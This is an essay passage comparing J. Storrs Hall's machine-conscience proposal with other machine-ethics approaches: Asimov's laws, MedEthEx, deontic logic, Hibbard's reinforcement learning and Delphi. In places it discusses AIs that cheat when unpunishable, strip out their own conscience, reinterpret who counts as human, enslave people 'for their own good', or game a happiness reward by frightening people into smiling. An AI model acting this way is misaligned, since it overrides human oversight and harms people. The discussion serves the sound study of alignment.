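The gains from trade can also become very small. If you became a hundred times faster, you could make eight doohickeys yourself in 72 seconds. Making twelve widgets to trade for Joe's eight doohickeys at the old rate would take 54 seconds, so trading would save you 18 seconds a day. His labour would hardly matter to you, but you might still want his workshop, electricity and materials, because you could produce far more with them.

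Hall makes nearly the same point elsewhere in the chapter. He writes that when two agents with different goals could both use a resource, each will serve its own goal better by using the resource itself. Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes, Yudkowsky argues that such an AI could hurt you without hating you. You are made of atoms that it could use for paperclips, so it would make fewer paperclips if it left you alive.

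Hall had some evidence that plunder is a poor strategy. He cited a 2006 World Bank survey in which natural resources made up 2 percent of wealth in rich countries and 26 percent in poor ones. Most of the wealth in rich countries came from people's skills and from institutions such as the rule of law, which a conqueror could easily destroy. This gives humans a good reason not to rob each other, but an AI that can do all the skilled work itself loses little by destroying human skills.

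Hall also argued that intelligence makes people more honest, pointing out that criminals tend to have lower IQs. McCluskey replied that this is reassuring only if the number of criminals is what matters, since one fairly clever person, such as Mao, can do enormous harm. McCluskey was also unsure whether trade would protect humans. Neanderthals had little time to adapt to the knowledge that modern humans were accumulating, and it was not obvious to him that learning to trade would have saved them. Hall mentions the extermination of our nearest relatives in the same chapter, but uses it to argue that better ideas have improved us since.

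### The conscience that self-interest cannot replace

The conscience Hall described in 2000 makes a player obey rules even when cheating looks profitable, so it would help with one that nobody can punish. But by 2007 he expected AIs to need this restraint less, because he thought their wider experience and deeper understanding would show them the long-term benefits of morality. That could be enough among equals, but a much stronger AI might understand the situation perfectly and see that it would gain by cheating.

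Such an AI would also have a reason to remove any conscience that held it back. The Foresight Institute published an address to future AIs that warns them a conscience will sometimes seem "a royal pain and hindrance", and they will be greatly tempted to bypass it when they revise their software. Hall's invariants do not remove that temptation. If Omohundro is right about goal preservation, an AI that already cared about people for their own sake would not be tempted.

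## How does Hall's proposal compare with other ways of making machines moral?

Not every critic of the Three Laws thought machines would become cleverer than people. Some critics wanted to replace the laws with better principles, and others wanted machines to learn how to behave. Their methods differ mainly in how much the designer supplies and how much the machine has to learn.

### Faults that ordinary robots would have

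Writing for computer professionals in 1993 and 1994, Roger Clarke treated Asimov's stories as tests of a design. He concluded that the stories disprove Asimov's initial idea that a set of rules can reliably constrain robots.

Some of the failures he collected happen because the First Law can only prevent harm that the robot foresees. In one story, a murderer tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve the milk to the victim. Neither robot knows it is poisoning anyone, so neither breaks the law as a robot would understand it.

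A robot that understands more can fail in another way, by reinterpreting who counts as human. Clarke describes two robots who ask which humans are fit to give them orders. They decide to ignore "shape and form" and conclude that they are the fittest humans available. Hall feared this kind of reinterpretation, and the robots do it without changing their own code.

Clarke then proposed extra laws that Asimov's robots would need. One of them, the "Procreation Law", forbids a robot to help design or build another robot unless the laws will govern the new one too. Clarke therefore identified the problem of lawless successors 13 years before Hall discussed it in *Beyond AI*. His law would stop a robot from building such a successor on a human's orders. But a robot that could reinterpret or delete the First Law could do the same to the Procreation Law.

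He also thought robots would need a high-level controller to detect a possible breach and report it or shut the robot down. He wondered whether to call this controller a "conscience". It would enforce laws that engineers had written, whereas a machine with Hall's kind of conscience would learn its moral code from a society.

### A robot that cannot defend itself

Susan Anderson, in *Asimov's “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics*, objected in 2005 to what the laws would do to robots. Her example is Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", about a robot called Andrew who wins his freedom in court and wants people to accept him as a man. On his way to a library, Andrew meets some bullies who order him to undress and take himself apart. The Second Law makes him obey, and the First Law stops him from fighting back because he might hurt them, so he is saved only when a human friend arrives.

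Anderson argues that the laws are unsatisfactory whether or not robots have moral standing, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. If robots do have moral standing, the laws make them slaves. She thinks Asimov's robot Andrew passes most of the tests for moral standing that philosophers have proposed, such as being able to suffer, being self-aware and wanting the freedom he claims.

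For the case where robots have no moral standing, Anderson relies on an argument from Immanuel Kant. Kant believed that people have no direct duties to animals but should still not be cruel to them, because cruelty to animals makes people harder towards each other. Anderson thinks the same would be true of robots that resemble us. In the story, the bullies go on to insult the man who rescues Andrew.

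The argument about slavery is strong if robots like Andrew exist, although Anderson admits that it would be very hard to tell whether a real robot had feelings. The Kantian argument depends on whether mistreating robots makes people crueller, and a scene in a story is not evidence of that. In making this argument, Anderson also blames the laws for what humans do. In a note to the 2007 journal version of her paper, she conceded that the laws strictly give humans no permission to do anything, though she thought people would naturally read them that way.

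A smaller change might also protect Andrew. Clarke points out that robots in Asimov's later novels question an order to destroy themselves and need a good reason to carry it out.

Hall predicted that clever machines would reject instructions that favour humans, while Anderson thinks it would be wrong to impose such instructions even on a robot that never rebelled.

### Learning a principle from medical cases

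Anderson wanted machines to follow better principles, and she worked with the computer scientist Michael Anderson on MedEthEx, a program that could find such a principle. It deals only with cases in which a patient has refused a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

The designers gave the program three duties from medical ethics: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. They scored how well each action meets each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for a high degree of satisfaction. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic that would probably save her life, because she has an irrational fear of medicines. The scores might be:

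| Duty | Try again | Accept the refusal | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Avoid harm | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Do good | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The duties conflict, and the scores don't determine how much autonomy should count against harm, so the program has to learn this from cases ethicists have already judged. It begins with the overly general hypothesis that every action is better than every other, and adds conditions until the hypothesis fits all the judgements.

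It arrived at the principle that the health worker should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any harm or a serious loss of benefit. The patient's irrational fear means her decision is not fully autonomous, and she will be harmed without the drug, so the worker should try again. If she understood the danger and were refusing freely, the worker should accept her decision.

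This type of problem has only 18 possible cases. The developers trained the program on four of them, and reversed each one to provide an example of a wrong choice. The resulting principle gave the answers ethicists favoured in the other 14.

That is a good result from four examples, and the developers believed nobody had stated the principle before. But the program had little left to learn, because people had already chosen the duties and the scale. Someone also had to tell it whether a patient's fear was irrational, which may be the hardest part of the decision. This is Hall's problem of "formalist float", the gap between a symbolic description and the situation it describes.

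The Andersons later used the same principle in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how quickly. EthEl then reminds the patient, and contacts the doctor only when the possible harm has become serious enough to justify overriding the patient's wishes.

Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, count this sort of learning as significant ethical reasoning because balancing the duties is a difficult problem. They contrast it with a machine that offers insulin whenever a patient's blood sugar reaches a fixed level, because that machine only applies a rule, even though its decisions matter morally.

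### Proving that an action is permissible

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that people choose an ethical code and translate it into a deontic logic, a formal language for reasoning about what is permitted, forbidden or obligatory. The robot therefore has no moral principles to learn. It may perform an action only if it can prove that the code permits it. It must also do whatever the code makes obligatory, unless its obligations conflict.

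For example, a hospital's code might forbid robots to withhold pain relief from any patient who needs it. A robot could then reason as follows:

1. For every person *x*, if *x* is a patient and needs pain relief, withholding it from *x* is forbidden.
2. Mrs Jones is a patient and needs pain relief.
3. Therefore, withholding pain relief from Mrs Jones is forbidden.

Bringsjord and his co-authors preferred proof to testing because a robot can pass every test and still fail in the next situation, while a proof covers every situation that fits its assumptions. They also wanted robots to use a style of proof that people find natural, so that human supervisors could follow the reasoning and step in when the logic could not settle a question.

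However, the assumptions may be false. If the robot's cameras mistake Mrs Jones for a visitor, the first line no longer protects her, and the robot can leave her in pain even though its reasoning is flawless. The logic also filters the robot's actions, and Hall warned that a machine that could redesign itself might remove such a filter. That risk matters less for the hospital robots that Bringsjord and his co-authors had in mind, as long as engineers control the software.

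### Emotions instead of laws

Bill Hibbard, in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, shared Hall's distrust of written laws. He pointed out that every legal system contains ambiguities and conflicts that only an intelligent judge can resolve. The laws are no safeguard if machines judge their own, and if humans are the judges, machines much more intelligent than we are will overwhelm us with problems too complex for us to follow. Bringsjord's human supervisors also face this difficulty, although a hospital robot would not overwhelm them as a superintelligent machine might.

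Hibbard proposed using reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to repeat behaviour that earns rewards. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability into more powerful machines as an inborn emotion, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. The machines would learn the rest from experience and human teachers.

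Hibbard saw that rewarding a machine for raising average happiness would be dangerous. If one person's happiness is 9 and another's is 3, the average is 6, and the machine could raise it to 9 by killing the unhappy person. He wanted machines to value each human separately, as a mother values each of her children, but he gave no formula for this. His machines would also see only the outward signs of happiness, so one might learn to get smiles by frightening people into smiling.

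Hall and Hibbard both wanted machines to start with a built-in disposition and learn the rest. Hall's machine would be ready to learn a society's rules, while Hibbard's would care whether people are happy.

Hall and Hibbard disagreed sharply about self-interest. Hibbard thought selfish machines would be very dangerous, and he would let a machine look after itself only to serve people better. Hall expected self-interest to survive every redesign and relied on it to make cooperation worthwhile. Hibbard's approach is better suited to a machine so powerful that nobody can punish it, because it would still want people to be happy. But it would also have the power to act on any mistake in its idea of happiness.

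### Where Hall fits

In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), Allen, Wallach and Smit wrote about much more ordinary machines and dismissed the idea that robots would enslave or exterminate us. When Colin Allen drove from Texas to California, his credit card company's computer flagged his purchases as suspicious and blocked his card at a petrol station. A phone call solved the problem. Allen and his colleagues asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused someone a life-saving operation.

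Allen and Wendell Wallach divide approaches to building moral machines into top-down and bottom-up. A top-down designer starts with a moral theory or explicit principles and writes rules for the machine to follow. A bottom-up designer starts with data about human behaviour and lets the machine work out suitable responses through learning or simulated evolution. Allen said on a Carnegie Council podcast that neither approach works alone and that a useful system must combine them, because it needs to learn and respond quickly but also needs explicit principles to reflect on what it has learned.

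The proposals divide the work like this:

| Proposal | The designer supplies | The machine learns |
|---|---|---|
| Three Laws | Ranked rules | No moral principles |
| Bringsjord and colleagues | A formal moral code and a way to prove what it permits | No moral principles |
| The Andersons' program | Duties, scores and judged cases | How to balance the duties |
| Hibbard | An emotional response to human happiness | Which actions make people happy |
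| Hall in 2000 | A readiness to learn and obey moral codes | The moral code |

The machine conscience Hall proposes acquires its code bottom-up, by learning the rules of its society. It then works more like a top-down system, because those rules override the machine's self-interest and even its common sense.

This is still not quite the hybrid that Allen wants. In 2000, Hall distrusted people's attempts to revise their own moral code. He came closer to Allen's position in 2007, when he argued that greater understanding makes people and machines more moral.

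Hall's proposal is also the least specific. His essay explains what a conscience would do but not how to program one. It makes sense, then, that his two chapters in the 2011 collection *Machine Ethics* are in the sections on the nature of the field and on its future. Anderson and Anderson's introduction lists Clarke and Bringsjord in the section on approaches to building ethical machines. A designer who wanted to follow Hall would still have to choose a society for the machine to learn from, and find a way to check that it had learned to be good and not just to appear good.

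### The case for explicit rules

The best argument for explicit rules is that people can read them in advance and check the machine's conduct against them. A bank can forbid its cash machines to pay out money without the right card and code, and an auditor can look for breaches. The philosopher James Moor calls such a machine an "implicit ethical agent", because its designers have done the moral thinking for it. Giving a cash machine a conscience would be unnecessary and would make it harder to predict.

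Rules are also useful when a machine has to make moral decisions itself. Susan Anderson argues that people will accept such a machine only if it can justify its actions by an acceptable principle. If EthEl contacts a doctor against a patient's wishes, the patient can ask for the principle and dispute it. She adds that a machine can apply a principle consistently, whereas people often abandon theirs when they become emotional.

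Explicit rules are also easier to correct than a learned conscience, because engineers can at least find a written rule and change its wording. Clarke warned that most machine values would be implicit, with their effects scattered across the system, so a later generation might struggle to replace them. He was criticising Asimov's laws, but his warning is a better argument against a learned conscience.

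This is a problem for Hall's plan to have AIs earn trust by publishing their utility functions. The plan would work well if the values were written as readable rules, but if a machine had learned its values from experience, the published code might be no easier to interpret than a scan of someone's brain.

However, reading a rule does not tell people how the machine will interpret it. The philosopher Marcus Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, argues that designers face a choice between three bad options, and he illustrates two of them with the film *I, Robot*:

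- **Strict interpretation.** A robot at a car crash saves a detective and leaves a child to die, because the child has a slightly lower chance of survival.
- **Flexible interpretation.** The central computer decides that protecting humanity from harm allows it to enslave people for their own good.
- **Learning from human behaviour.** The machine copies human wrongdoing, and its greater abilities may make the results worse.

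Scenes from a film cannot show how likely these failures are, but the danger of learning from people applies to Hall's proposal too, since his machine would probably accept slavery if its society did. Arvan proposes that machines imagine different pasts and futures, as people do, and keep negotiating with others about what moral principles mean. That might catch some bad interpretations, provided the machine still has to listen to the people who object.

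### Language models

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021, was an early attempt to teach moral judgement to a language model, a program that learns patterns in text. Its developers trained it on people's judgements about particular situations. Users could type in a situation, and Delphi returned a short verdict, such as that the action was wrong or acceptable.

On the podcast, Colin Allen described how easily users could get bad answers from Delphi. It rated mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children as wrong, but genocide as acceptable if it saved a certain number of people. It also gave users racist and sexist answers, and within weeks the developers had added warnings that it was only a research experiment. When Allen gave Delphi a description of a system like itself, it rated putting such a system online as unacceptable.

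Allen blamed the purely bottom-up design. The developers had rejected the top-down approach because philosophers had tried it for centuries without success, and he said they never considered a hybrid. His criticism is convincing in the case of genocide. The user had typed the word, so even a crude rule that genocide is never acceptable would have caught the mistake. The criticism is less convincing in the case of the potatoes, where Delphi already behaved as if it had a crude rule against violence but lacked an understanding of the situation.

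The potatoes example is also evidence against part of Hall's diagnosis. He blamed formalist float for the failures of traditional, symbolic AI, but Delphi had learned from examples and still reacted to a word without grasping what was happening. Learning a society's judgements is therefore not always enough to overcome it. However, Delphi was not a full test of the conscience Hall proposed, because it only gave verdicts and never had to act on them against its own interests. Language models have also become far more capable since 2021, so Delphi's blunders are weak evidence of what current models understand.

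Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules in the constitution it has published for its language model, Claude, but keeps a few fixed prohibitions. This makes sense if the prohibited acts are easy to recognise and almost never justified, because a fixed rule then rarely gives the wrong answer and people can easily check whether the model has broken it. The conscience Hall proposes could also include such prohibitions, since it too holds a machine to rules that sometimes look worth breaking.
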